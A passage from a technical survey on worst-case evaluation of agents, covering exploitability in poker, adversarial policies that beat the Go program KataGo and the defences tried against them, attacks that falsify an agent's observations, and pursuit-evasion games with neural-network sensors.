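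Lexpop has a version for such sets of models. It extracts a controller, finds the model in which this controller does worst, adds that model to the training set and trains the network again. Hudák and colleagues gave this version and the algorithm from *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) one hour each per task and compared them. The 2025 algorithm improves a controller directly, using the full model.

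On a drone task with 3,200 possible models of up to 44,000 states each, Lexpop's controllers had an average worst-case success probability of 0.59, compared with 0.01 for the older algorithm. But the older algorithm was so slow that the researchers had to limit it to one memory value, so part of the gap may come from its lack of memory. On a rover task with 86 states, the older algorithm did slightly better than Lexpop, with an average worst-case reward of 299 compared with 295.

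When Hudák and colleagues picked the training models at random on the drone task, training became unstable and the extracted controllers performed much worse in the worst case.

Extraction also loses more performance when the controller must handle many models. On a task with 7,056 models, the gap between the network and its controller widened as the network improved. A copy of the network without the limit on memory values matched the original, so the researchers attribute the gap to that limit. A good simulated result for the network would therefore have been weak evidence for the controller's guarantee.

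The models in these experiments have different transitions and rewards, but they share the same rule for what the agent observes. Robust POMDPs can also include uncertain observation probabilities, and *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) covers changes in what a policy observes. All this work assumes a known rule that connects states to observations, which is harder to write down when a neural network processes a camera image.

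## Poker and Go: searching for the most damaging opponent

In the last section, hidden states followed a fixed model or set of models. In a game, the hidden part of the world can include an opponent who studies the agent's policy and picks the moves that hurt it most.

Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors for one point per game, choosing rock with probability 0.4, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.3. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40 percent of the games and loses 30 percent, so they gain an average of 0.1 points per game. On average, always playing rock would gain nothing, and always playing scissors would lose 0.1 points per game.

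The best response to a fixed policy is the opponent strategy that gains the most against it, which here is to play paper every time. An opponent who mixes moves gets an average of the three results above, which can't be higher than the best of them. A search for the best response can therefore ignore opponents who act at random.

A policy's exploitability is how much the best response's average result exceeds the value of the game, which is the average result when both sides play as well as possible. Rock-paper-scissors has a value of 0, so this policy's exploitability is 0.1. If the agent instead plays each move with probability 1/3, its exploitability is 0. When both players play that way, neither can gain by changing policy, so their policies form a Nash equilibrium.

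An opponent who always plays rock only breaks even against the 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 policy, so testing against that opponent would not reveal the weakness. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that in larger games, tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents. A best response to one opponent can also do badly against others. Always choosing paper is the best response to this policy, but it loses every game to an opponent who always plays scissors. *StratFormer* (2026) notes that a best response in poker can be highly exploitable if its model of the opponent is wrong.

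### Predictable random draws

Playing each move with probability 1/3 protects the agent only if the opponent can't predict the next move. Most programs compute a sequence of seemingly random numbers from a starting number called a seed. An opponent who knows the method and the seed can compute every move in advance and win every game, which raises the exploitability from 0 to 1.

An opponent may also be able to work out the seed from the agent's moves. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, and each observed move rules out about two thirds of those that remain. After 25 moves, the chance that any wrong seed still fits is about half a percent. An opponent could play at random for 25 games, try all the seeds on an ordinary computer and win from then on. Developers often fix the seed to make experiments repeatable, and if they forget to change it before deployment, the opponent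 doesn't have to search. A cryptographic generator with a long secret seed solves the problem.

The Markov chains in earlier sections contain only the policy's probabilities, so they are the same whether its random number generator is secure or predictable. To account for a predictable generator, the analyst has to let the opponent see each random draw before moving.

### Three-card poker by hand

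Kuhn poker shows how to find a best response when the agent's card is hidden. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. The first player passes or bets another chip. If the first player passes, the second can also pass or bet. When either player bets, the other calls by matching the bet or folds and loses the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

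Suppose the agent ignores its card and picks each of its two options with probability 1/2. The table gives the best response of an opponent who moves second and the opponent's average gain in chips.

| Opponent's card | If the agent bets | If the agent passes | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| King | call, +2 | bet, +1.5 | +1.75 |
| Queen | call, 0 | bet, +0.5 | +0.25 |
| Jack | fold, −1 | bet, −0.5 | −0.75 |

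An opponent holding the queen can't tell whether the agent has the jack or the king, so it has to respond to both the same way. Calling a bet wins two chips half the time and loses two half the time, for an average of 0, which is better than folding and losing one.

Averaged over the three cards, the opponent gains 0.417 chips per hand. The same calculation gives 0.5 when the opponent moves first. If the players take turns going first, neither has an advantage, so the agent's exploitability is the average of the two results, 0.458. *BluffJAX* (2026) reports the same value for a uniformly random policy, and 2.37 for a uniformly random policy in Leduc hold'em, which has six cards and two rounds of betting.

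An agent that acts at random must therefore also use the right probabilities. In Leduc poker, *StratFormer* computed a policy with an exploitability below one millionth.

An opponent who could see the agent's card would gain 0.5 chips per hand instead of 0.458. An analysis that gives the opponent too much information still produces a valid upper bound on the agent's loss, but the bound is too high.

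### Every possible opponent in limit hold'em

In heads-up limit Texas hold'em, two players each have two private cards, and five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting with fixed bet sizes. Stakes are measured in units of the big blind, a forced bet at the start of each hand. According to *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015), the game has 3.16 × 10¹⁷ states. Players can't tell many of these apart, which leaves 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points.

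Once the agent's policy is fixed, the opponent faces a partially observable problem. Such problems can be undecidable in general, but a hand of poker always ends, so a program could in principle go through every possible hand. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, estimated that this would take ten years at three billion states per second. (They counted 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states, about three times the later figure.)

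They made the calculation feasible by organising it around public states, which contain only what both players know: the shared cards and the bets so far. The program works as follows:

1. It starts with a list of the 1,326 pairs of cards the agent might hold, with their probabilities.
2. Whenever the agent acts, the program multiplies each pair's probability by the probability that the policy takes this action with that pair.
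3. At the end of a hand, it computes the average winnings for each pair the opponent might hold, using the agent's weighted list.
4. It then works backwards. At the opponent's decisions, it keeps the best action for each of the opponent's pairs separately. At the agent's decisions and at each deal, it adds up the values of the branches.

The opponent's choice depends only on its own cards and the public state, so it never uses information that a real player would lack. Johanson and colleagues estimate that handling all the pairs together made the calculation about 110 times faster. Treating suits as interchangeable where possible made the tree of public states 21.5 times smaller. The whole calculation took 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors.

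The same method can compute a worst-case failure probability. If the opponent's payoff is 1 when the agent fails and 0 otherwise, the opponent's best average payoff is the highest failure probability that any opponent with this information can cause.

The results showed that an agent's tournament performance is a poor guide to how much it could lose to its most damaging opponent. An agent that folds every hand loses 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Rockhopper, the top-ranked agent in the main 2010 computer competition, would lose 300 to its best response. A version of Hyperborean lost to Rockhopper by about 3, but would lose only 135 to its own best response.

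### What "essentially solved" means

Bowling and colleagues computed a much better policy, called Cepheus, with an algorithm that plays against itself. For each action at each decision point, the algorithm keeps a running total, called regret, of how much more that action would have earned than the policy did. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If the regrets are 0 for folding, 3 for calling and 1 for raising, the next version of the policy calls with probability 0.75 and raises with probability 0.25.

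The algorithm ran for 68.5 days on 200 computers. A best-response calculation then showed that the final policy's exploitability is 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which is the most any opponent can win against it on average.

A game is weakly solved when someone has found a policy that achieves at least the game's value from the start, whatever the opponent does. Cepheus falls very slightly short, so Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" weakly solved. Their criterion is that a lifetime of play couldn't reliably distinguish the policy from a perfect one. They imagine someone who plays the best response without a mistake for 70 years, at 200 hands an hour and 12 hours a day. That makes about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the threshold is

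1.64 × 5 / √(200 × 12 × 365 × 70) ≈ 0.00105 big blinds per hand.

Against Cepheus, this player would expect to win about 60,000 big blinds over a lifetime, with a standard deviation of about 39,000, so the player would still have a 6 percent chance of finishing behind.

In an extended version of the paper, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) played Cepheus against older programs. All figures in the table are in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

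| Program | Exploitability | Average loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |

Hyperborean 2009 lost less to Cepheus than Polaris 2008 did, yet Hyperborean's exploitability was almost twice as high. Even a match against a nearly perfect opponent like Cepheus can fail to reveal a large weakness, because Cepheus plays to avoid losing and doesn't adapt to the other player's mistakes.

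The guarantee of 0.986 is an average over many hands, so Cepheus can still lose badly in any one session. The guarantee also holds only if the opponent can't see Cepheus's cards or predict its random draws.

### A quick search in no-limit poker

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their chips, and the version used in computer competitions has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, too many for anyone to compute an exact best response. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, instead used local best response, an opponent that looks only one action ahead.

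Local best response also keeps a list of the agent's possible cards and updates it after every action, using the policy's known probabilities. To evaluate a bet, it assumes that the agent either folds at once or calls, and that nobody bets again. Suppose the pot is 10 big blinds and it is considering a bet of 10. The agent would fold 60 percent of its possible hands, and local best response would win 20 percent of the time against the rest. The bet is worth

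0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10) = 4.4 big blinds.

If it would beat half of the hands the agent folds, its overall chance of winning without a bet is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38. Not betting is then worth 3.8 big blinds, so it bets.

Local best response follows the rules of the game, so it can't win more on average than the true best response. Its winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability, apart from sampling error. For some programs, the probabilities of each move can only be estimated by repeated sampling. Lisý and Bowling take many samples for this estimate, then draw a new, independent sample for the move the program makes. If local best response had access to that draw, it could win more than a legitimate opponent, and the result would no longer be a lower bound.

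They tested four programs built for the annual competition, including the second- and third-placed ones from 2016. Each lost more than 3 big blinds per hand, over four times what it would have lost by folding every hand. In the competition, the top three programs' results against each other had differed by less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. Much of the weakness came from grouping similar hands to make the game small enough to solve. Programs based on regret minimisation have since beaten professional players, but those wins, like the competition results, don't bound the programs' exploitability.

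Such a search can easily miss a program's weaknesses. Another program tested distinguished every hand but had a strategy that covered only a few bet sizes. Local best response lost 0.536 big blinds per hand against it when limited to those same sizes, although an exact best response with the same limit would have won 0.09. Local best response won 2.4 big blinds per hand when it could choose from 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds.

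Local best response also won more against Hyperborean 2013 when it had to delay betting. It won 0.6 big blinds per hand when it could bet from the start and 5.1 when it had to wait until the third round, because betting early made Hyperborean fold before it had put much money in the pot.

### Training an opponent for Go

Local best response relies on knowledge of poker. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues generalised it in *Approximate Exploitability* (2020) by training an opponent with search and reinforcement learning. In small games, the trained opponent's winnings converged to the true exploitability. In large games, it learned to exploit strong programs, including a version of AlphaZero, which learns board games by playing against itself.

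In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture groups of stones by surrounding them, and try to control the larger area. Both players see the whole board, but the game has about 10¹⁷² states, too many to compute an exact best response. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then explores possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits per move.

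The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run this network on any position but couldn't see the weights. Training began with weaker versions of KataGo, because an untrained adversary that loses every game learns slowly.

The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. After Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing prematurely, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

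The researchers repeated the training against the protected version. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often just one move before.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search, with the passing rule | 1,048 | 100% |
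| 4,096, with the passing rule | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and at 10 million it takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The last win rate comes from only 50 games, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 58 to 84 percent. Even 58 percent would be remarkable for an adversary that loses to human amateurs.

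If the players swap colours, each side's expected win rate under optimal play is 50 percent. The opponent wins 97 percent of its games against KataGo, so KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points, minus a small allowance for sampling error.

The attack also worked on two other superhuman programs, though less often. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the research team learned the attack from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Keeping a program's network secret is therefore not a reliable way to protect it.

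### Three defences

After the discovery, KataGo's developer added positions with such rings to its training. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a newer version with 32 visits. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it won 47 percent of games against the same version with 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a new program with a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case KataGo's type caused the weakness. The table shows how new adversaries did against the defended programs. The 27 percent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account by FAR.AI, the research institute that did the work.

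| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, last adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
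| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from taking a stone back. This attack was new, but most of the others were variations on the ring, and a human can handle them as easily as the original. The transformer result rules out KataGo's network type as the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only itself may rarely meet the positions it misjudges.

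The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds of training, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier adversaries it had trained against. Training KataGo to resist known attacks also took relatively little computing, and finding those attacks took 18 times as much. But the separately trained adversary in the table needed less than 5 percent as much computing as the defended program.

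That adversary also shows why failing to find a damaging opponent is weak evidence of safety. With 4,096 visits per move, the defended program lost only 4 percent of games to it, and training the adversary further didn't help. But the last adversary from the nine rounds won 42 percent of games against the same program, even when the program used 16 times as many visits. A tester who had only the weaker adversary might have wrongly concluded that 4,096 visits made the program safe.

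An agent's worst case is at least as bad as its result against any one opponent, because the best response does at least as well as that opponent. If that opponent fails, another may still succeed. The exact calculation for limit hold'em also gives an upper bound on how much any opponent can win, so Bowling and colleagues can make a claim about every opponent, while the Go researchers can't.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which looks for weaknesses without training an opponent, by searching for varied situations in which an agent performs badly. This is faster and works with any type of agent, but it again gives only a lower bound on the worst case.

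### Attackers who change what the agent sees

The adversaries in Go could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Other attackers interfere with the agent directly. Some control its actuators, as in the braking section, or take away some of its options. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) covers attacks of this second kind on agents that play small poker games. Others falsify the agent's observations.

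Let B(s) be the set of observations an attacker can show the agent in state s. The worst-case probability of failure within k steps is then

F(s, k) = max Σₐ π(a|o) · Σ T(s, a, s′) · F(s′, k − 1),

where the maximum is over the observations o in B(s), and everything else is the same as in the earlier recursion.

In the three-cell corridor, an agent that sees its cell plays right, left, right and arrives in three steps. Suppose an attacker can make it see a neighbouring cell instead, but only once. If the attacker does this in cell 1, the agent plays left and loses one step. If the attacker waits until cell 2, the agent goes back to cell 1 and loses two, so in the worst case it arrives in five steps. The false observation does more damage than blocking one command, which would delay the agent by only one step, because it sends the agent in the wrong direction.

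An attacker who strikes as soon as possible would miss this, so the worst attack requires planning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) showed in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* that when the agent's policy is fixed, an optimal attacker exists and the attacker's task is itself an MDP. For larger problems, they trained a neural network as the attacker and found it much stronger than earlier attacks. As with the adversaries in Go, the damage such a network does is only a lower bound on the worst possible damage.

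Zhang and colleagues measure the damage in lost reward, which can hide the failure an engineer cares about. A false fuel reading might hardly change a taxi's average reward but make the taxi much more likely to run out of fuel. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (2022), Gross, Simão and colleagues therefore measure how much an attack changes the probability of a chosen temporal property. They compute this change exactly, using the same kind of Markov chain as for the small games. They also use model checking to verify whether a policy withstands attacks, which gives an upper bound on the damage, but only for models small enough to check.

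The set B(s) should contain only changes that a real attacker could make. Wang and colleagues criticise another group's attack on KataGo, developed around the same time as theirs. That attack added two moves to the board position KataGo saw, which implied that KataGo had chosen a poor move itself, but an attacker who could force KataGo's moves could just make it resign.

If the attacker in the corridor can falsify every observation, it can keep the agent that sees its cell in cell 1 forever by making it go left every time. The memoryless agent that goes right with probability 0.6 ignores its observations, so the attacker can't affect it. But it arrives within five steps only 30 percent of the time, while the agent that sees its cell always arrives in time if the attacker can falsify only one observation. Which agent is better depends on how often observations are wrong, and they can be wrong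 even without an attacker when a neural network interprets a camera image.

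## Pursuit and evasion with a neural network as sensor

An opponent who knows which inputs a neural network misclassifies can exploit those errors. In *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2023) study a game that combines a neural network sensor with hidden state and random strategies. A pursuer chases an evader around a square with sides of 3 units, divided into nine cells. The pursuer earns 100 points at each step when both players are in the same cell. Its only sensor is a small neural classifier that takes the pursuer's own coordinates and outputs one of the nine cells. The evader knows both exact positions.

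The players move at the same time. The evader can go one unit up, down, left or right, and the pursuer can also move diagonally. The classifier's reports don't depend on the evader, so the pursuer has to search without seeing its target.

If the pursuer follows a fixed route, an evader that can predict it always escapes, because the evader always has at least two cells to choose from and at most one of them is the pursuer's next cell. The pursuer therefore has to move at random to guarantee any chance of a capture.

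### A game in which one side sees everything

A partially observable stochastic game adds a second player to a POMDP. The current state and both players' actions determine the probability of each next state. In the one-sided version, only the first player lacks information. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) bases that player's policy on the player's own past actions and observations. The second player's policy can also use every past state and both players' past actions.

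The value of the pursuit game is the highest average reward, discounted at each step, that the pursuer can guarantee against every evader.

The pursuer keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the states it might be in. Suppose it takes action a₁ and then receives report o. If u₂(a₂|s) is the probability that the evader chooses a₂ in state s, the new belief is

b′(s′) = Σ b(s) · u₂(a₂|s) · T(s, a₁, a₂, s′) / N

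for every state s′ that produces report o, and 0 for all others. The sum runs over the old states s and the evader's actions a₂, and N makes the probabilities add up to 1.

For example, if the pursuer knows that the evader is in a corner and assumes that it will move to either neighbouring cell with equal probability, then after one step it gives each of these cells a probability of 1/2. The classifier's reports help the pursuer work out its own position. Suppose the pursuer could be in the left or the middle column, moves right, and receives a report that it is now in the right column. If the classifier is accurate, the pursuer must have started in the middle column.

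The evader sees everything the pursuer sees, so it can work out the pursuer's belief. If both players lacked information, each would need beliefs about the other's beliefs, then beliefs about those, and so on.

### The classifier's polygons

The preimage of a report is the set of positions that produce it. The classifier has one hidden layer of 14 ReLU neurons, and each neuron switches on or off along a straight line. These 14 lines cut the square into at most 106 pieces. Within a piece, the network's score for each cell is a linear function of the position, so the border between two reports is also straight. For example, if the scores for two neighbouring cells are 3 − 2x and x, the report changes at x = 1. The preimages therefore consist of polygons, 48 in total.

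In the cruise-control abstraction, octagons only approximated the regions where the network behaved in a certain way. These polygons follow the network's borders exactly.

The program also needs regions whose states behave alike at the next step. It moves each region according to every pair of actions, cuts the result wherever the report or the value changes, and moves the cuts back to the original region. If the report changes at x = 1.1 and the pursuer can move right by one unit, the program needs another cut at x = 0.1. The number of regions grows as the calculation continues, which is one reason the method is slow.

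From a single known start, the game is finite. Every move has a fixed length, so each player can reach at most nine positions inside the square, which makes at most 81 pairs. The polygons matter because they extend the calculated values to other positions in the same regions.

A classifier with two inputs and 14 neurons is far simpler than a camera system. *Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023), which treats the problem without an opponent, allows classifiers that take images as well as sensor values. But an image of 100 by 100 pixels would give the classifier 10,000 inputs, so the polygons would become shapes in 10,000 dimensions. The analyst would also need a formula for the image the camera records at each position.

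### Closing in on the value

Yan and colleagues compute a lower and an upper bound on the value and improve both. The lower bound comes from a list of plans, each with the reward it guarantees from each state. Suppose plan 1 guarantees 10 points if the evader is on the left and 2 if it is on the right, while plan 2 guarantees 3 and 8. If both sides are equally likely, the plans guarantee averages of 6 and 5.5, so the lower bound is 6.

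The upper bound relies on the fact that extra information never hurts the pursuer. If the value is at most 12 when the pursuer knows the evader is on the left and at most 10 when it knows the evader is on the right, then it is at most 11, the average of the two, when both sides are equally likely. If a direct calculation lowers the bound for the equally likely case to 8, the bound for a belief that gives the left side a probability of 0.75 falls from 11.5 to 10, halfway between 8 and 12.

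The program can't calculate bounds for every belief, because there are infinitely many. It uses heuristic search value iteration, which concentrates on beliefs that matter for the starting position:

1. At the current belief, solve the game for one step, once with the lower bounds as the value of what follows and once with the upper bounds.
2. Use the two results to improve the bounds at this belief.
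3. Continue to the next belief where the gap between the bounds most exceeds its tolerance, weighted by the probability of getting there.
4. When no such gap remains along this path, go back through the beliefs on it and improve their bounds again.

The program repeats this until the gap at the starting belief is small enough. Yan and colleagues prove that the gap eventually shrinks to any chosen size, but their proof gives no useful limit on the running time. The table shows most of their pursuit results.

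| Game | Discount | Minutes | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pursuer, known start | 0.7 | 15 | 5.07 | 9.18 |
| One pursuer, known start | 0.7 | 120 | 5.28 | 6.63 |
| One pursuer, two possible starts | 0.7 | 120 | 4.53 | 11.57 |
| One pursuer, known start | 0.9 | 120 | 22.39 | 58.91 |
| Two pursuers, known start | 0.7 | 120 | 14.13 | 39.94 |

With a discount of 0.7, the upper bound starts at 333.33, the total reward for catching the evader at every step forever. The bounds tighten most early on, because each new plan makes the later calculations larger. A discount closer to 1 gives more weight to distant steps, which makes the gap between the bounds harder to close.

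### A strategy that inherits the lower bound

The pursuer also needs a way to choose its moves, which a bound on the value doesn't provide. In *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2024) compute the moves during the game by solving one linear program per step for each player.

For each state in its belief, the pursuer also stores a target, which is the average reward it must still earn if that state is the true one. The linear program finds action probabilities and new targets that meet the old targets whatever the evader does. For example, if the target is 5 points and the evader is in another cell, the pursuer earns nothing on this step, so with a discount of 0.7 the next targets must average at least 5/0.7, or about 7.1. The first targets come from the lower bound, so the pursuer's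 average reward over the whole game is at least that bound.

To update its belief, the pursuer has to guess the evader's strategy. A wrong guess doesn't break the guarantee as long as the belief still includes the true state, because the targets hold separately for each state. If the pursuer assumed that the evader always goes up, its belief would exclude the true state when the evader went left. The pursuer therefore assumes that all the evader's actions are equally likely. As a result, the belief can contain many states, which makes the linear programs large.

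### What a value between 5.07 and 6.07 means

In the 2024 experiment, with a discount of 0.7, a reward of 100 and a limit of two hours, the value was between 5.0699 and 6.0665. Catching the evader once, with certainty, at the eighth step would be worth 100 × 0.7⁸ = 5.76, about the same as an 8.2 percent chance of a single capture at the first step. So we cannot tell from the value alone how likely a capture is or how soon it would happen.

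It does set some limits on both. The game continues after a capture, so a pursuer that caught the evader at every step from the first would earn 100 × (0.7 + 0.49 + …) = 233 points, the most any run can earn if the players start in different cells. To average at least 5.07 points, the pursuer must therefore catch the evader in at least 2.2 percent of runs. Yan and colleagues conclude only that the pursuer can eventually catch the evader with positive probability.

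The lower limit is even weaker with a deadline. A run without a capture in the first 10 steps could still earn up to 6.6 points later, so an average of 5.07 doesn't guarantee any captures by step 10.

A capture by step k earns at least 100 × 0.7ᵏ points, so the upper bound of 6.07 means that the best evader can keep the probability of capture within k steps to at most 6.07/(100 × 0.7ᵏ). Each row of the table gives a lower and an upper limit on the highest capture probability that the pursuer can guarantee.

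| Steps | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.087 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.021 | 1 |
| No deadline | 0.022 | 1 |

An engineer who needs a 95 percent chance of capture can conclude that seven steps are too few, but can't tell whether any longer deadline would be enough.

In principle, the same method could answer the deadline question with different rewards. The game would end at the first capture, the state would include a step counter, and a capture at step t would earn 1/0.7ᵗ points if it met the deadline. For example, a capture at step 3 would be worth about 2.9 points, which the discount reduces to 1. The value of the game would equal the guaranteed probability of a capture by the deadline. But the counter would make the game larger, and the calculation already takes hours. *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially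 Observable Stochastic Games* (2026) works directly with games whose value is the worst-case probability of meeting an objective.

### A coarser classifier

Yan and colleagues also trained a less accurate classifier. It has 50 polygons, two more than the first, but their borders match the true cells poorly. In a simulated run, the pursuer starts in the centre cell, but the classifier places it in a corner and is wrong again at the next step. The evader exploits such errors by hiding in cells that the pursuer won't visit, and the researchers describe the pursuer's performance as considerably worse.

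The bounds don't confirm this. The run with the coarser classifier appears to be the only one that finished early, after three minutes, with a value between 34.97 and 35.97. That run used a discount of 0.99, so a capture after 50 steps would still earn 60 points, compared with almost none at a discount of 0.7. A fair comparison would use the same discount and starting position for both classifiers.

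The harm in this example also seems to come from the model's rule that the reported cell determines which moves are available. A pursuer that the classifier places in the bottom-left corner can't go left or down, wherever it really is. A pursuer that knows its starting position could work out its later positions from its own moves, without any sensor, so a more accurate classifier gives it the right set of moves but no new information about its position.

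### Will the pedestrian cross?

In the second example, the player with limited information is a vehicle and the fully informed player is a pedestrian at a crossing. A classifier trained on a public video dataset uses the pedestrian's last two positions relative to the vehicle to rate the pedestrian as unlikely, likely or very likely to cross. The vehicle can brake, keep its speed or accelerate. At each step, the pedestrian moves at a running pace of 4.5 metres per second, either towards the other side or back.

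The researchers simulated the vehicle's strategies against a pedestrian who always crosses. In one run, the classifier recognised the pedestrian's intention early and the vehicle avoided a crash. In two others, the classifier recognised it much later, and for one of these the researchers couldn't find a strategy that was always safe. Late recognition matters because the vehicle brakes at only 3 metres per second squared. It needs about 11.6 metres to stop from its top speed of 30 kilometres per hour, and the model covers only the last 10 metres.

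The guarantees are too weak to rule out strategies that always crash. A crash loses 200 points before discounting, and the reported values are shifted so that a run without a crash scores 666.67. From one known start, with a discount of 0.7, the guaranteed score after two hours was 620.54, so the average loss is at most 46.1 points. A one-step crash at the fifth step, about a second and a half into the run, reduces the score by only 33.6 points, so a strategy that always crashes then would still meet the guarantee. With two possible starts, the guaranteed score was 526.34, which is low enough to allow a strategy that always crashes at the first step.

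The upper bound stayed at 666.67. The researchers chose starting points from which the vehicle should be able to avoid a crash, but an upper bound can't prove that it can. The vehicle also gets no reward for making progress, so a strategy of stopping permanently could score as well as one that was both safe and on time.

### Checking a pursuer that has already learned

In both examples, the classifier is learned, but the program builds the strategy, with a guarantee. An engineer with a trained pursuer instead wants to know how well that particular policy does in the worst case.

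If the pursuer's policy is fixed, the evader faces an ordinary MDP, and solving it gives the evader's best response. Finding this response is easier than in poker because the evader sees the whole state. Yan and colleagues use the same idea in a proof, where the evader can choose its best response to a fixed pursuer separately for each starting state.

For a memoryless policy π, let C(p, e, k) be the guaranteed probability of a capture within k steps when the pursuer is at p and the evader at e. It is 1 if they are in the same cell, and 0 if they are in different cells and k = 0. Otherwise,

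C(p, e, k) = min Σₐ π(a|o(p)) · C(pₐ, e′, k − 1),

where the minimum is over the positions e′ that the evader can reach, o(p) is the classifier's report and pₐ is the pursuer's position after action a.

Suppose the pursuer is in the centre and moves to each of the eight surrounding cells with equal probability. If the evader is in a corner, it can't reach the centre in one step, so the pursuer catches it with probability 1/8. If the evader is in the middle of a side, it can move into the centre just as the pursuer leaves, so the guaranteed probability of capture is 0.

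With one known start, this check involves at most 81 pairs of positions. For a recurrent pursuer, the state would also have to include its memory, for example as a finite-state controller. The earlier value bounds are still useful for comparison, because no policy can guarantee more than 6.07 points from that start. If the best evader limits a trained pursuer to 2 points, a better strategy could guarantee at least 3 more.

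### When neither side sees everything

As in Kuhn poker, assuming that the opponent sees everything is cautious. The pursuer's guarantee of 5.07 points therefore still holds if the real evader can't see the pursuer. The upper bound of 6.07 may not hold, because the pursuer could do better against a less informed evader. An engineer who wants to protect the evader can't rely on this model, because the evader's guarantee depends on information it may not have.

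In a game where both players lack information, each player's choice depends on its own private history of actions and observations. A player with four actions and nine possible observations can have 36 histories after one step and 46,656 after three. *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues, 2025) converts such games into fully observable ones without changing their values or equilibria. Each state of the new game is a probability distribution over the hidden state and both players' histories.

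They tested three versions of their algorithm on several games, including pursuit on tiny grids. On two 3 × 3 grids with a horizon of three, their best version found strategies with an exploitability of 0, while an older search method timed out after two hours. With a horizon of four, the best version had an exploitability of 0 on one grid and 6 on the other, compared with 95 for another version on that second grid. A regret-minimisation algorithm ran out of memory. The best version discards some intermediate results to save time and can lose its formal guarantee as a result, so the separate check of exploitability matters.

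In *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs*, Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026) reduce the computation needed for each update from exponential to polynomial. They do this by having their program choose a rule for one player first and then the other player's response, although the players still move simultaneously in the real game. Once the first rule is fixed, the program can find the best response separately for each of the second player's histories. They report much better results than with earlier methods.

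Both methods assume finitely many states and a fixed number of steps. *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) studies games without a time limit. It replaces the players with virtual players who see only the history both sides share and choose rules for how the real players should act on their private information. For games with neural classifiers, Yan and colleagues leave the two-sided case to future work and suggest starting with games where both players receive the same observations.
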